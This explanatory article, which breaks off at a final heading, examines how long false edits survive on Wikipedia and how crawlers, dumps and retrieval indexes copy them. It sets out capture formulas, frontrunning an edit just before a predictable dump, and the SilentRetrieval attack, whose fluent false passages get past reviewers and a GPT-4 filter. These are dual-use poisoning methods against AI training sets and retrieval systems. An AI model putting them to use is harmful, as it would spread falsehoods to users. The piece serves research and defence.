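# How long planted text must survive on a wiki to reach AI datasets and search indexes

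## How an edit gets from a wiki page into an AI system's copy

A wiki is a website whose visitors can change its pages, usually without asking anyone first. Wikipedia is the best known. Its openness attracts vandalism, including jokes and false reports that a living person has died, but volunteers and programs undo most of it quickly. Search engines and AI companies copy the same pages in bulk. If a program copies a page while it contains false text, the copy keeps that text even after the page is corrected. How often this happens depends on how long bad edits last and when programs copy the page.

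### From saving to revert

Suppose someone replaces the mayor's name with a false one in the Wikipedia article on a small town. When they save the change, the wiki software stores a new revision, which is a saved version of the page with its own permanent number and time stamp. Older revisions stay in the page's history. On most pages, readers see the newest revision immediately.

Some wikis hold edits back for review. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) describes FlaggedRevs, an add-on that can show readers the last reviewed version of a page until an established user approves the newer one. German Wikipedia voted to keep that setting. Some smaller wikis asked to show the newest version by default, which exposes readers to vandalism and removes nearly all of the tool's benefit. English Wikipedia has a narrower version called Pending Changes, which it treats as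 a kind of page protection. Administrators turn it on when, for example, a rarely edited page draws unusual amounts of vandalism, and edits by new or unregistered users then stay hidden by default until someone reviews them. These tools don't necessarily protect a copy, because a program that fetches the newest saved revision instead of the displayed one could pick up the false mayor while human readers still see the true one.

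On an ordinary page, an edit goes live before it is reviewed, though a filter may block cruder vandalism at the moment of saving if it matches patterns of common vandal phrases. ClueBot NG, a program that scores edits by machine learning, automatically reverts those it classes as vandalism. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) describes it as a crucial part of the site's defences, alongside patrols, watchlists and the blocking of repeat offenders. Other bots put suspected vandals in a queue, and human editors decide whether to revert their edits, according to *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025).

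Patrollers work from a running list of recent edits across the whole wiki, which they can narrow to edits by new editors or to articles on living people, according to Wikipedia's *Help:Recent changes*. A watchlist covers only the pages an editor has chosen to follow. For each edit, it shows the time, the editor's summary and a "diff" link to exactly what changed, according to Wikipedia's manual for editors. The edit naming the false mayor contains no swear word and looks like a routine update, so a filter or a bot may well let it pass. It then stays up until a patroller gets suspicious or someone who knows the town looks at the page.

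That person makes a revert, an edit that undoes an earlier one by restoring the previous text. If the good text is revision 1 and the text with the false mayor is revision 2, the revert usually creates a revision 3 with the same text as revision 1. Revision 2 remains in the history, and the time to revert is the gap between the time stamps of revisions 2 and 3. During that gap, both people and programs that open the current page get revision 2.

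### Where a program may read the page

Wikis publish dumps, which are bulk copies of their pages made on a schedule. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, lists several kinds on its *Wikimedia Downloads* page, including monthly dumps of the editable source text and, through its commercial service, regularly updated bulk copies of articles as readers see them. For a large wiki, programs work through the pages one after another, so the false mayor enters the dump only if the edit is in place when they reach this article. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that outsiders could predict when Wikipedia articles would be copied.

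The kind of dump also matters. Many dumps contain only the current revision of each page, so they include revision 2 only if it is current when the program reads the page. A full-history dump includes revision 2 even if the program reads the page after the revert, but it also includes the revert and both time stamps, so a careful user can leave revision 2 out.

A crawler is a program that collects web pages by visiting them one after another. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, attribute about 35% of all pageviews on the foundation's sites to bots. Human readers concentrate on the same few topics, while crawlers read in bulk and visit unpopular pages too. Being obscure therefore does little to protect the town's article from copying, and it may mean that fewer editors are watching. The foundation keeps temporary copies of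 popular pages in data centres near its readers, but an edit invalidates them, as Petrillo and Müller note in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. A crawler should therefore get more or less what a human visitor would get at the same moment.

The Wikimedia Foundation sees companies scraping material that its free dumps already contain. Mueller, replying to readers beneath the article on crawlers, suggested that companies that scrape the whole web probably want tools that work on any site rather than special ones for Wikimedia. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* assumed that nobody building a dataset would crawl Wikipedia, because Wikipedia forbade it.

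The remaining route is a live request, in which a program fetches a page when it needs it, perhaps because a user has just asked a question. The foundation's commercial service has an interface that supplies single articles on demand. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on the web by themselves, also fetch pages this way. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported on the foundation's investigation of agents that it attributes to OpenAI. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same findings, reports millions of automated requests and millions of pages crawled, mostly on Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts, and its media library Wikimedia Commons. This is weak evidence about encyclopedia articles, but it does show that agents can read a wiki at all hours and in volume.

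When any of these programs reads the page while the planted text is on it, that event is a capture.

### Training copies and retrieval copies

The effect of a capture depends on what the copy is for. A training copy is text in a dataset that a language model learns from by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Wikipedia has long been a standard source for these datasets. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, the English edition supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT (an early and influential language model from Google), 1.5% of the Pile (a widely used text collection), and all of the WikiText dataset.

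Reverting an edit on the wiki changes neither the dataset file nor the weights of a model already trained on it. To remove the text, someone has to build a new dataset from a later reading of the wiki and train again, and other people may keep downloading the old file in the meantime. The paper means this when it describes a dump as keeping a reverted edit "forever". However, one false sentence among billions may have no visible effect on a model. Capture is therefore necessary but not sufficient for poisoning a training set, which means placing text there to change what an AI system does.

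A retrieval copy is stored in an index, the collection of texts that a search engine or AI system searches when it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives passages from an index along with the user's question and uses them to answer. A single false sentence can be enough to affect an answer, since a question about the town's mayor will fetch the damaged passage. The repair is also simpler, because the operator's program only has to read the page again and replace the old copy. Until it does, the revert has no effect on the index. The time between two readings of the same page is the refresh interval.

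The problem is older than language models. After Wikipedia replaced a hoax biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler in 2005, the hoax stayed up for three more weeks on two websites that took their text from Wikipedia.

Experiments suggest that AI systems often don't notice when their copy of a text is out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had reversed, and gave models documents from before the reversal. The documents flipped 30% of answers from right to wrong for Meta's Llama and 37% for Alibaba's Qwen. With an explicit instruction to follow the document, the figures were 66% and 75%. Also having the current text in the index only partly solves the problem. In tests using *HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information, search components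 that took dates into account still had a nearly 50% chance of placing an outdated passage among the top five results.

These documents were once true, unlike vandalism, and a model might reject a crude insult but accept last year's drug guideline. An edit that names a false mayor is more like the outdated guideline than the insult.

Dates help less against vandalism than against ageing facts. Ahmed and colleagues cut the rate of wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points by ranking recent documents higher, provided the dates were accurate. But revision 2 is newer than the good text it replaced, so this method ranks the vandalised text higher until the index also holds revision 3. *NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) stores single facts as managed records and uses revision history, among other clues, to work out when each fact was valid. It drops invalid facts before ranking, and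 raised temporal correctness by 9 percentage points over ordinary retrieval. Somebody still has to go back to the wiki for the later history, both for this kind of system and for one that records which revision it uses.

A live request may leave no lasting copy. The next request after the edit is reverted gets the correct text, but the user who asked earlier has already received the wrong answer.

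### The capture condition

Let *e* be the time at which someone saves the damaging edit, and *L* the length of time it lasts. A program captures the edit if it reads the page at some time *r* with

e ≤ r < e + L

and otherwise it does not. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* states the same condition as two ways to fail. The edit can come too late, after the program has already read the page, or too early, so that an editor reverts it before the program arrives.

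Nobody knows *L* in advance for a given edit, but researchers can measure it across many past edits. The survival function S(t) is the share of damaging edits still in place at time *t* after they were made. It starts at 1 and falls as editors find the damage. If nobody ever notices some of the edits, it never reaches zero.

Take first an edit made with no knowledge of the copying schedule. A program reads the page at a fixed refresh interval *T*, and the edit falls at a random moment between two readings. The wait *u* until the next reading is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*. Given a wait of *u*, that reading captures the edit if the edit lasts longer than *u*, which has probability S(u). Averaging over all possible waits gives

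P(random) = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ S(u) du

If the editor instead knows when the reading will happen and makes the edit a time *d* before it, there is nothing to average:

P(timed) = S(d)

Making an edit shortly before a predictable reading is called frontrunning. Both formulas assume that edits made near a reading survive as long as other edits do. If the readings fall at night, when fewer patrollers are awake, S(t) should be estimated from edits made at night. The timed formula also assumes that the editor knows the reading time exactly. If the editor knows it only roughly, the formula should use the average of S(d) over the possible values of *d*, counting cases where the edit comes too late as zero.

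The two results can be far apart. Suppose every damaging edit lasts exactly 10 minutes and a program reads each page once a day, or every 1,440 minutes. S(u) is then 1 for the first 10 minutes and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 10, and an edit made at a random time has a 10/1,440 chance of being copied, or about 0.7%. An edit made 5 minutes before the reading is certain to be copied because S(5) = 1, but one made 15 minutes before is removed before the program reads the page.

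Real edits vary in how long they last, and for randomly timed edits the slow reverts can matter more than the typical ones. If instead nine edits in ten last 10 minutes and the tenth lasts more than a day, the median is still 10 minutes, but the chance of capturing a randomly timed edit rises from 0.7% to about 10.6%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the long-lasting edits. They make no difference for an edit timed 5 minutes ahead, since every edit survives at least that long. The median time to revert is therefore a poor guide to random capture on its own, while frontrunning depends on how many edits survive the first few minutes.

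An index that reads a page less often is less likely to capture a random short edit, but it keeps any edit it captures for longer. If each reading replaces the previous copy, the two effects cancel on average. In the first toy example, a random edit stands on the wiki for 10 minutes and has a 0.7% chance of spending a full day in the index, so its average time in the index is also 10 minutes. With weekly readings the average would still be 10 minutes. The effects do not cancel with frontrunning. The edit made 5 minutes before the daily reading also stands on the wiki for 10 minutes, but it stays in the index for the whole day, 144 times as long.

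## How long damaging edits last on Wikipedia

Editors and bots undo about half of the vandalism they catch on English Wikipedia within roughly five minutes. Much of the rest lasts for hours, and a small share lasts for months. Nearly all of these figures come from studies that identify damage by its repair, so they leave out unrepaired damage. There is less evidence on false text that looks true, and its survival times are much longer.

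### The first few minutes

Viégas and colleagues (2004) found that mass deletions, in which someone removes all or nearly all of an article, lasted a median of 2.8 minutes. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, quote the figure but describe mass deletion as relatively uncommon and trivial for software to detect. The figure doesn't cover subtler edits, such as a false mayor's name, which would be harder to spot.

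A few years later, a much larger set of edits gave a median lifespan of about 80 seconds for vandalism. West, Kannan and Lee (2010), in *Detecting Wikipedia Vandalism via Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Revision Metadata*, found the vandalism by searching for rollbacks in a record of about 298 million edits up to November 2009. Rollback is a one-click revert for "blatantly unproductive" edits, and about 4,700 trusted users could use it at the time. The wiki software writes a standard summary for each rollback, so a program could find them and trace nearly all of them to the edits they removed. West and colleagues ignored rollbacks by bots, so a person had judged every edit in the set. This left 5.7 million offending edits, nearly 1.8 million of them in articles during the final year.

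Cobb measured by hand how long vandalism lasted in June 2009 and published the results in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors about the site. Cobb took 100 random articles, read back through each page's history to the most recent clear case of vandalism, and then read forward to the edit that corrected it. Cobb found 25 cases, of which 23 had been corrected and two were still on the page. The median time to correction was four minutes. Similar unpublished counts by Cobb one and two years earlier had given five and six minutes. Cobb thought patrollers caught most blatant vandalism within seconds, while ordinary readers and editors came across the rest by chance.

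The most recent large set of revert times comes from the researchers who found that outsiders could predict when a dump would copy each article. It covers all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. The researchers counted an edit as a revert if its summary contained one of a fixed set of phrases that editors often use when reverting, assumed that it undid the edit just before it, and measured the time between the two. About half of the reverts came within 5 minutes, but 35% took more than 30 minutes, 32% took more than an hour, and about 10% took more than a day.

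These shares are rough values of the survival function: S(5 minutes) is about 0.5, S(30 minutes) is 0.35 and S(60 minutes) is 0.32. The curve falls steeply at first, then flattens. An edit that has lasted half an hour has about a 91% chance of lasting a full hour (0.32/0.35). An outsider who misjudges the time of a reading by half an hour therefore loses little, provided the edit comes before the reading. The same researchers used this curve to estimate that 6.5% of English articles could have been poisoned.

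### The slow cases

Eleven of Cobb's 23 corrected cases lasted two minutes or less, and seven lasted more than an hour. The three longest lasted about 1.7 days, 10 days and 106 days. The mean of all 23 is about 5.2 days, but only two lasted that long. The 106-day case accounts for 89% of the total time, and without it the mean drops to under 14 hours. Another random sample of the same size could easily have included no case that long, or two.

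Cobb made the same point mathematically. The times roughly fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the survival function falls as a power of time:

S(t) ∝ t^(−α)

with α somewhere between 0.25 and 0.40. On such a curve, every tenfold increase in time removes the same proportion of the edits that are left. If α is 0.25, then 56% of the edits that have lasted 10 minutes will last 100 minutes, and 56% of those will last 1,000 minutes. If α is 0.40, the figure is 40%. Whenever α is 1 or less, the mean of the distribution is infinite. No real edit can outlast Wikipedia, so in practice this means that the average tends to rise as a sample grows and takes in longer cases.

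Cobb concluded that about 10% of vandalism lasts for months or even years, but this rests on very few cases. Only one of the corrected edits lasted more than a month, and Cobb didn't give the ages of the two uncorrected ones. As a reader commented under the article, an uncorrected edit might have been only a day old. Still, the small sample agrees fairly well with the large one from 2021–2022. If both uncorrected edits count as long-lasting, 36% of Cobb's cases lasted more than an hour and 20% more than a day, compared with 32% and about 10% in the large sample.

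The slow cases make capture much more likely for an edit made at a random time. Suppose a service reads a page once a day. The chance of capture is the average of S(t) over the 1,440 minutes between readings. Four points don't fix the whole curve, but since S(t) never rises, they do set limits:

lower limit: (5 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.35 + 30 × 0.32 + 1,380 × 0.10) / 1,440 ≈ 11%

upper limit: (5 × 1 + 25 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.35 + 1,380 × 0.32) / 1,440 ≈ 33%

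In the example where every edit lasts 10 minutes, a daily reading had a 0.7% chance of catching a given edit. With these shares, it would catch at least one in nine randomly timed edits, even though half of them disappear within about five minutes. This assumes that the reverts in the 2021–2022 series represent damaging edits fairly, which is doubtful for reasons given below.

Priedhorsky and colleagues instead estimated how often people viewed a page while it was damaged. They found 2.1 million incidents of damage in the roughly 57.6 million revisions made to English Wikipedia from September 2002 to October 2006. To estimate past views, they scaled server logs from April and May 2007 to the site's traffic in earlier years. Editors repaired 42% of the incidents within one estimated view, but 11% lasted beyond 100 views, 0.75% beyond 1,000, and 0.06%, or 1,260 incidents, beyond 10,000.

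Views are a good measure of harm to human readers, but a poor measure of the risk that a program will copy the damage. The paper describes repair within one view as essentially immediate, but on an article with one visitor a week, damage could stand for days and still count among the 42% repaired within one view. A dump made during those days would include the damage.

Damage can also last on popular pages. In early 2006 someone deleted all the text of the article "Message", which was for a time the top Google result for that word. The page stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. People edited the article only about once every 19 days, and Priedhorsky and colleagues suggest that perhaps none of the many thousands who saw the empty page were Wikipedia editors. Across the site, the researchers found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed an article and how often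 they edited it.

Damage can also last when an editor repairs only part of it. In October 2005 a vandal replaced the introduction of the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with text calling him a college student and a liar. The next day an editor deleted the false text but didn't restore the introduction, which stayed missing through five more revisions, until February 2006. The damage lasted several months if the missing introduction counts, but only one day if the concern is planted falsehoods, because a program that copied the page in December would not have collected the false text.

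### Why the medians differ

A 2026 figure for how long new editors' reverted edits last is far higher than the others. In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026) followed 34,073 newcomers to English Wikipedia who had asked a volunteer mentor a question. They used page histories to find when each newcomer's edits were reverted and by whom. Over the two-week periods they studied, 12,666 article edits were reverted within 48 hours. Newcomers undid 1,375 of these edits themselves, after a median of 1 minute. Other editors reverted the rest after a median of 105 minutes.

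The 80-second figure from 2010 and the 105-minute figure from 2026 cover different kinds of edits, so they don't show that Wikipedia slowed down. West and colleagues counted only edits that a trusted user considered blatantly unproductive. The newcomers behind the 2026 figure had asked for help, mostly about editing Wikipedia, and most were probably trying to improve the articles. Their mistakes would be less obvious than a swear word, and an editor may need to read the paragraph or check a source before deciding. For a plausible false statement from a new account, 105 minutes is probably a better guide than 80 seconds, although it comes from a mentor's pupils rather than a sample of people who plant false text.

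Self-reverts can also lower a median survival time. Newcomers made 83% of their self-reverts within 10 minutes of the edit, and Zhou and colleagues think most of the edits were small slips or tests. Such edits were never going to last, so they don't belong in an estimate of how long planted text survives. The phrase-matching behind the 2021–2022 series doesn't separate self-reverts from other reverts.

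Some reverts have nothing to do with damage. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) measured how long bots' edits to articles lasted before another bot reverted them. The median was 62 days across all the languages studied, with 13 days in Japanese and 138 days in English. The English median rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Gaps this long suggest that the bots were seldom in conflict. For example, one bot may change a link that another bot had set correctly months earlier. A study of vandalism that counted these reverts would greatly overstate how long the longest-lasting damage survives.

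Researchers therefore need to distinguish repairs from other reverts, and each method has its own errors. Priedhorsky and colleagues counted a revert as a repair only if it restored an earlier text exactly and its summary mentioned vandalism or showed that the editor had used an anti-vandalism tool. To test this rule, three judges read 676 reverted revisions without seeing the revert summaries and decided by majority which were damaged. By their judgment, 23% of the revisions the rule picked out were not damaged (a precision of 0.77), and the rule missed 38% of the damaged revisions (a recall of 0.62). A stricter rule, which accepted only summaries that explicitly mentioned vandalism, raised precision to just 0.80 and cut recall to 0.17.

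These errors distort the results most for the longest-lasting incidents, because few real incidents last that long. Nine incidents in the Minnesota data appeared to have lasted beyond 100,000 views, but eight were false alarms and the ninth was the blank "Message" article.

Relying on rollbacks avoids much of this, but it over-represents damage that was repaired quickly. An editor can use rollback only while the vandal is the last person to have edited the page. After someone else edits it, editors have to remove the older damage with an ordinary edit or another kind of revert, and West and colleagues' dataset doesn't include those cases.

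The 2021–2022 series has a similar problem. Suppose a vandal changes the mayor's name at 9:00, someone corrects a comma at 9:50, and an editor restores the old text at 10:00. The method pairs the revert with the 9:50 edit and records 10 minutes, although the false name stood for an hour. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the times too short.

Cut-offs shorten the measured times further. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the foundation's staff and volunteers track technical work, sets out how to test Automoderator, a tool that reverts vandalism automatically. The plan is to compare the median time to revert before and after the tool is introduced, with separate baselines for the ten Wikipedias with the most editing and for Indonesian, the pilot wiki. The working definition of vandalism is an article edit that a different editor reverts within 12 hours, made by someone with fewer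 than 15 edits whose first edit was less than 48 hours before. This is a sensible way to test whether a tool speeds up routine patrol, but the definition excludes edits that last longer than 12 hours, so the medians can't be read as estimates for all damaging edits.

In Cobb's data, the median for all 25 cases, including the two uncorrected ones, is 5 minutes. Applying a 12-hour limit removes five cases and lowers the median to 2 minutes. The newcomer study has a 48-hour limit, and its counts imply that about one in five reverts came later than that, so its median of 105 minutes would be longer without the limit.

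The first version of a Wikidata analysis on Wikimedia Phabricator, *Run analysis of revert time and number changes over time for wikidata*, also left out reverts that took more than 48 hours. A colleague suggested using the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times and so gives less weight to very slow reverts. This helps to show whether typical reverts are getting faster from month to month. It is less useful for estimating how likely a daily or monthly reading of the wiki is to capture a damaging edit, because very slow reverts account for much of that risk. The same colleague warned that December, January and September look unusual, so even a good estimate for one month may be wrong for the next.

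Several readers objected that Cobb had sampled articles instead of edits, so an article that vandals attacked every day counted the same as one they had attacked once in five years. In West and colleagues' data, only 2.4% of articles had five or more offending edits, but these articles received 51.8% of all edits. The article on George W. Bush alone had 6,546 offending edits. If editors watch such pages closely, Cobb's median is too long for the average act of vandalism. However, giving each article equal weight is reasonable for a false statement on an article chosen at random. A dump also copies each article once, however often people vandalise it.

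### What happens when a bot stops

Bots are part of the reason damaging edits are reverted quickly. One of them, ClueBot NG, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treated these outages as natural experiments and found that the time to revert damaging edits almost doubled overall while the bot was down.

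This is better evidence than a comparison of wikis with and without bots, because those wikis would differ in many other ways. It also fits an earlier change in the opposite direction. Priedhorsky and colleagues found that the chance of seeing a damaged page grew exponentially until June 2006, then dropped sharply when repair bots came into wide use. They cautioned it was too early to know whether the drop would last.

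If bots removed nearly all the damage, the increase would probably be larger than a doubling. Human patrollers with good tools are also fast, with a median of 80 seconds without any bot reverts. But S(t) clearly isn't fixed, so an estimate from ordinary weeks will be too low for a dump that runs during an outage. The operator who downloads the dump may never learn of the outage.

### Edits that nobody reverts

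A study that starts from reverts can't include an edit that no one has reverted. Priedhorsky and colleagues say so directly about damage that was still unrepaired when their data ended, and the same gap exists in West and colleagues' set, the 2021–2022 series and the newcomer study. Let *q* be the share of damaging edits that nobody ever reverts. The survival function for all damaging edits is then

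S(t) = q + (1 − q) × S_reverted(t)

where S_reverted(t) is the curve that the studies measure. Since *q* can't be negative, the measured curve is always too low or, at best, correct.

The error grows with the time since the edit. If *q* is 5%, S(60 minutes) rises only from 0.32 to about 0.35. S(1 day) rises from 0.10 to about 0.145, and about a third of the damaging edits still in place after a day are missing from the data. After a month, the missing edits could be most of the damage that remains. This bias therefore has little effect on a frontrunning estimate that depends on the first hour, but it can distort an estimate for a crawler that returns once a month.

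Nobody has a good figure for *q*. Two of Cobb's 25 cases (8%) were still uncorrected, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 25%. Cobb also missed some of the worst cases by looking only for the latest vandalism on each page. The sample would exclude a subtle lie from a year earlier if someone had since added an obscenity that an editor removed at once. One reader gave almost the same example.

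Unreverted damage can still disappear if an editor rewrites the paragraph for other reasons and removes the false statement without noticing it. The statement may have lasted a long time, but no revert marks when it was removed. Priedhorsky and colleagues quote earlier research in which 94% of identifiable reverts restored the old text exactly. That figure is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out repairs that nobody labelled as such.

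Statisticians have a standard method for cases that are still open when a study ends, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each time *tᵢ* when at least one correction happens, let *nᵢ* be the number of cases that are still uncorrected and under observation just before, and *dᵢ* the number corrected at that moment. Then

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), over all tᵢ ≤ t

A case that is still uncorrected after 200 days counts in every *nᵢ* up to day 200 and then leaves the calculation. It raises the estimate for those 200 days, and nobody has to guess when it will be corrected. Dropping the case, or treating day 200 as the day of repair, would make repair look faster than it is.

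The method works only if researchers know about the uncorrected cases, so they need a way to find damage that doesn't rely on reverts. The most direct way would be to insert errors and see how long they last. The researchers behind the 2021–2022 series agreed that this would be the most accurate method, but they judged it unethical and made no edits to Wikipedia.

### False text that looks true

Retracted scientific papers avoid this problem because public databases record when a journal withdraws a paper, so researchers can identify a misleading citation on Wikipedia whether or not an editor has noticed it. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Of these, 845 needed repair. 608 of those predated the retraction, and editors added the other 237 afterwards without warning readers in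 the text.

Time to correction ran from the day of the retraction or the day the citation appeared on the page, whichever was later, until an editor removed the citation or added a visible warning to the text. When the data ended in October 2024, 278 citations were still uncorrected. The median time to correction, estimated with the Kaplan–Meier method to account for these open cases, was 1,344 days, or nearly four years. The longest had gone uncorrected for 6,107 days, more than 16 years.

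A planted lie wouldn't necessarily last that long. Most of these citations were legitimate when editors added them, and a retraction doesn't create a Wikipedia edit that patrollers would see in their lists. A warning in the reference list also didn't count as a correction, on the grounds that many readers never look there. And a sentence that cites a retracted paper may still be true. The 237 citations that editors added after the retraction are closer to planted text, because they appeared among recent edits and stayed. The median covers both groups, so it doesn't show how long those 237 lasted.

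Citations that RetractionBot had flagged were corrected at about 2.3 times the rate of unflagged ones. The bot matches citations against a list of retracted papers and marks them for editors, who decide what to do with the text. No comparable list exists for facts such as the names of small-town mayors. Editors were slower to correct citations to more frequently cited papers, and Shi and colleagues suggest that they hesitate to challenge a source that appears authoritative. If so, a false statement with an impressive reference may last longer than one with no reference.

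People often disagree about what is false, even when they are looking for it. In the Minnesota study, three judges sorted 308 incidents that they had already classed as damage. By majority vote, 53% contained nonsense, 28% contained something offensive and 20% contained misinformation, such as a changed date, an inserted "not" or a false report that a public figure had died. All three judges saw misinformation in 28 incidents, exactly two saw it in 34, and only one saw it in another 64. The judges often spent a minute or two on research, whereas the paper's estimate for reviewing an average edit is 30 seconds. The sample included only incidents that an editor had reverted, so if editors overlook misinformation more often than obscenities, misinformation makes up more than 20% of all damage.

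Similarly, Cobb described most of the vandalism in the 2009 sample as "adolescent fooling around", but about 8%, or two cases, seemed to come from people who wanted to leave a lasting and almost invisible mark. They would misspell an obscure name, or change a location to another that looked right at first glance. Cobb associated such edits with the longest survival times. The published list gives survival times but doesn't describe the edits, so readers can't check whether the subtle ones lasted longest.

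The best-known hoax, a biography that falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the assassination of John F. Kennedy, fits the pattern because it stayed on Wikipedia for months. One case can't show how often this happens. A list of known hoaxes would also be incomplete because, like a list of reverts, it leaves out anything nobody has discovered.

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, tested whether fluent false text would get past reviewers, without posting any of it on Wikipedia. SilentRetrieval is an experimental attack on retrieval-augmented generation that produces passages on the subject of a chosen question to lead a language model towards a false answer. Three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience read 150 passages written as Wikipedia paragraphs, 50 from SilentRetrieval and 50 from each of two older attacks. They judged whether each would be likely to survive new page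 patrol, in which volunteers check newly created articles. They rated 78% of the SilentRetrieval passages likely to survive, against 34% and 12% for the older attacks. Their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The contrast with the older attacks is large enough to take seriously, since those attacks often produce awkward or garbled text that a reader would notice. The 78% figure is much less certain. If it means 39 passages out of 50, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 65% to 87%. The three volunteers also may not be typical of active patrollers. The test included no genuine Wikipedia paragraphs, so it isn't clear whether these passages in particular fooled the volunteers or whether they would have approved most fluent text.

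Real patrollers can also see the account's history, the rest of the page and the previous edit, which the volunteers couldn't. Qian acknowledges these limits and calls the results suggestive. In a separate test, automated checks did no better than the volunteers. A filter based on the language model GPT-4 flagged 14.2% of the SilentRetrieval passages, compared with 89.3% of those from the most easily detected attack. These results don't give a value for S(t), because the volunteers judged only whether a passage would get past an initial review, not how long it would last afterwards.

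## Google and Siri repeat Wikipedia vandalism, 2017 and 2018

By 2017 Google and Apple were both using Wikipedia to answer questions, and both sometimes retrieved a page while it was vandalized. Reporters and Wikipedia editors reconstructed three such cases, one of them only partly.

### "Nazism" in a Google panel

Less than a week before California's 2018 primary election, people who searched Google for "California Republicans" saw "Nazism" listed as an ideology of the state's Republican Party. The word appeared in a knowledge panel, a box of basic facts that Google shows next to its search results and fills partly from Wikipedia. VICE News first reported this on 31 May and noted that the word was no longer on the party's Wikipedia page. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, tweeted a picture of the panel and called it a disgrace, as Abrams (2018) reported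 in *House Majority Leader Kevin McCarthy Blasts Google*.

Google blamed Wikipedia vandalism, but published accounts disagree about which edit it copied. The Associated Press story, carried by Gadgets 360, describes two edits. An unregistered user added "Nazism" on 24 May, and another editor removed it a week later. A similar change on the afternoon of 31 May lasted only a minute. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, mentions only the one-minute edit, which it dates to "around 7:40 UTC" on 31 May. It suggests that Google happened to read the page during that minute.

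If Poynter is right, even a very fast revert didn't protect Google's users. If Google copied the first edit, it had about six days in which to do so. Other reports from the same week give enough times to put the events in order:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May, about 05:52 | An unregistered user adds "Nazism" to the Wikipedia page |
| 30 May | Another editor removes it |
| 31 May, morning in the US | Google's panel lists "Nazism" |
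| 31 May, 17:54 | McCarthy tweets a screenshot of the panel |
| 31 May, by 18:30 | The panel no longer has an ideology section |
| 31 May, about 19:40 | Someone adds "Nazism" to the page again, and an editor reverts it within a minute |

Moore (2018), in *Nazi Slur in Google Search Results the Tip of the Iceberg*, gives the time of the first edit as 10:52 on 23 May, California time. Moore doesn't specify morning or evening, but late evening fits the date in the Associated Press story, because by then it was already 24 May in UTC, the default time zone for Wikipedia's logs.

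The best evidence for the date of the removal is NewsBusters' *Google Blames Wikipedia ‘Vandalism’ for Calling CA GOP Beliefs ‘Nazism’* (2018). NewsBusters is a partisan conservative site, but it checked the page history on the day of the scandal and found that an editor had removed the word on 30 May. VICE's *Google Started a Political Shitstorm Because of Its Over-Reliance on Wikipedia* gives the same date. The Associated Press's "a week later" is therefore slightly too long. An earlier version of the AP story, published by Inquirer Technology as *Google blames Wikipedia for linking California GOP to Nazism* (2018), has "almost a week", which fits better.

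Moore instead dates the removal to 12:40 on 31 May, California time, and counts eight days of vandalism. That is 19:40 UTC, so Moore seems to have counted from the start of the first edit to the end of the second. This also explains Poynter's "7:40 UTC", which must mean 7:40 p.m. if the Associated Press is right that the second edit came in the afternoon.

By then the panel had already caused the scandal. TheBlaze's *Google search labeled California GOP's ideology as 'Nazism'* describes reproducing the result that morning and mentions someone who had already tweeted a picture of it. McCarthy's screenshot is the earliest with an exact time, which is encoded in the tweet's identification number. The one-minute edit came an hour and three-quarters after McCarthy's tweet, and over an hour after NewsBusters found the ideology section gone. Google therefore can't have copied the word from that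 edit, and its source was almost certainly the edit of 24 May.

Google's statement also fits this order. The company said the error would have disappeared by itself "once we processed the removal from Wikipedia". NewsBusters published the statement at 3:26 p.m., presumably Eastern time, about 15 minutes before the second edit, so the removal that Google had yet to process must have been the one from the day before. Even without the time stamps, Poynter's version would require a large coincidence, because a program that reads a page once a day has only a 1 in 1,440 chance of catching a randomly timed one-minute edit. The same program would be certain to catch an edit that lasted six days.

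Nobody outside Google knows when it copied the page. The panel still showed the word on the morning after the revert, so Google's copy outlasted the edit by at least several hours but less than two days. Quartz pointed out that the word could have appeared in search results for up to a week in total.

Google manually removed the panel's whole ideology section after reporters asked about it, although the California Democratic Party's panel kept its own. Google still had not restored the section near the end of June, according to *Google isn't responsible for Wikipedia's mistakes* (Zarasophos, 2018), an opinion piece by a Wikipedia editor. Wikipedia's editors restricted editing of the page by new and unregistered users to deter copycats.

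Google told Poynter that more than 99.9% of the Wikipedia edits that show up in its panels aren't vandalism. The Wikimedia Foundation estimated that about 2.5% of all daily edits are vandalism, so it may be at least 25 times rarer in the panels than on the wiki. Google's filters may not account for the whole difference, because editors revert much of the vandalism before Google reads the page. The 99.9% figure also measures edits, not views, so an insult that thousands of voters see counts the same as one that nobody sees. A simple word filter wouldn't have solved the problem, since "Nazism" is the correct entry for some parties.

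### Vandalism outside the visible text

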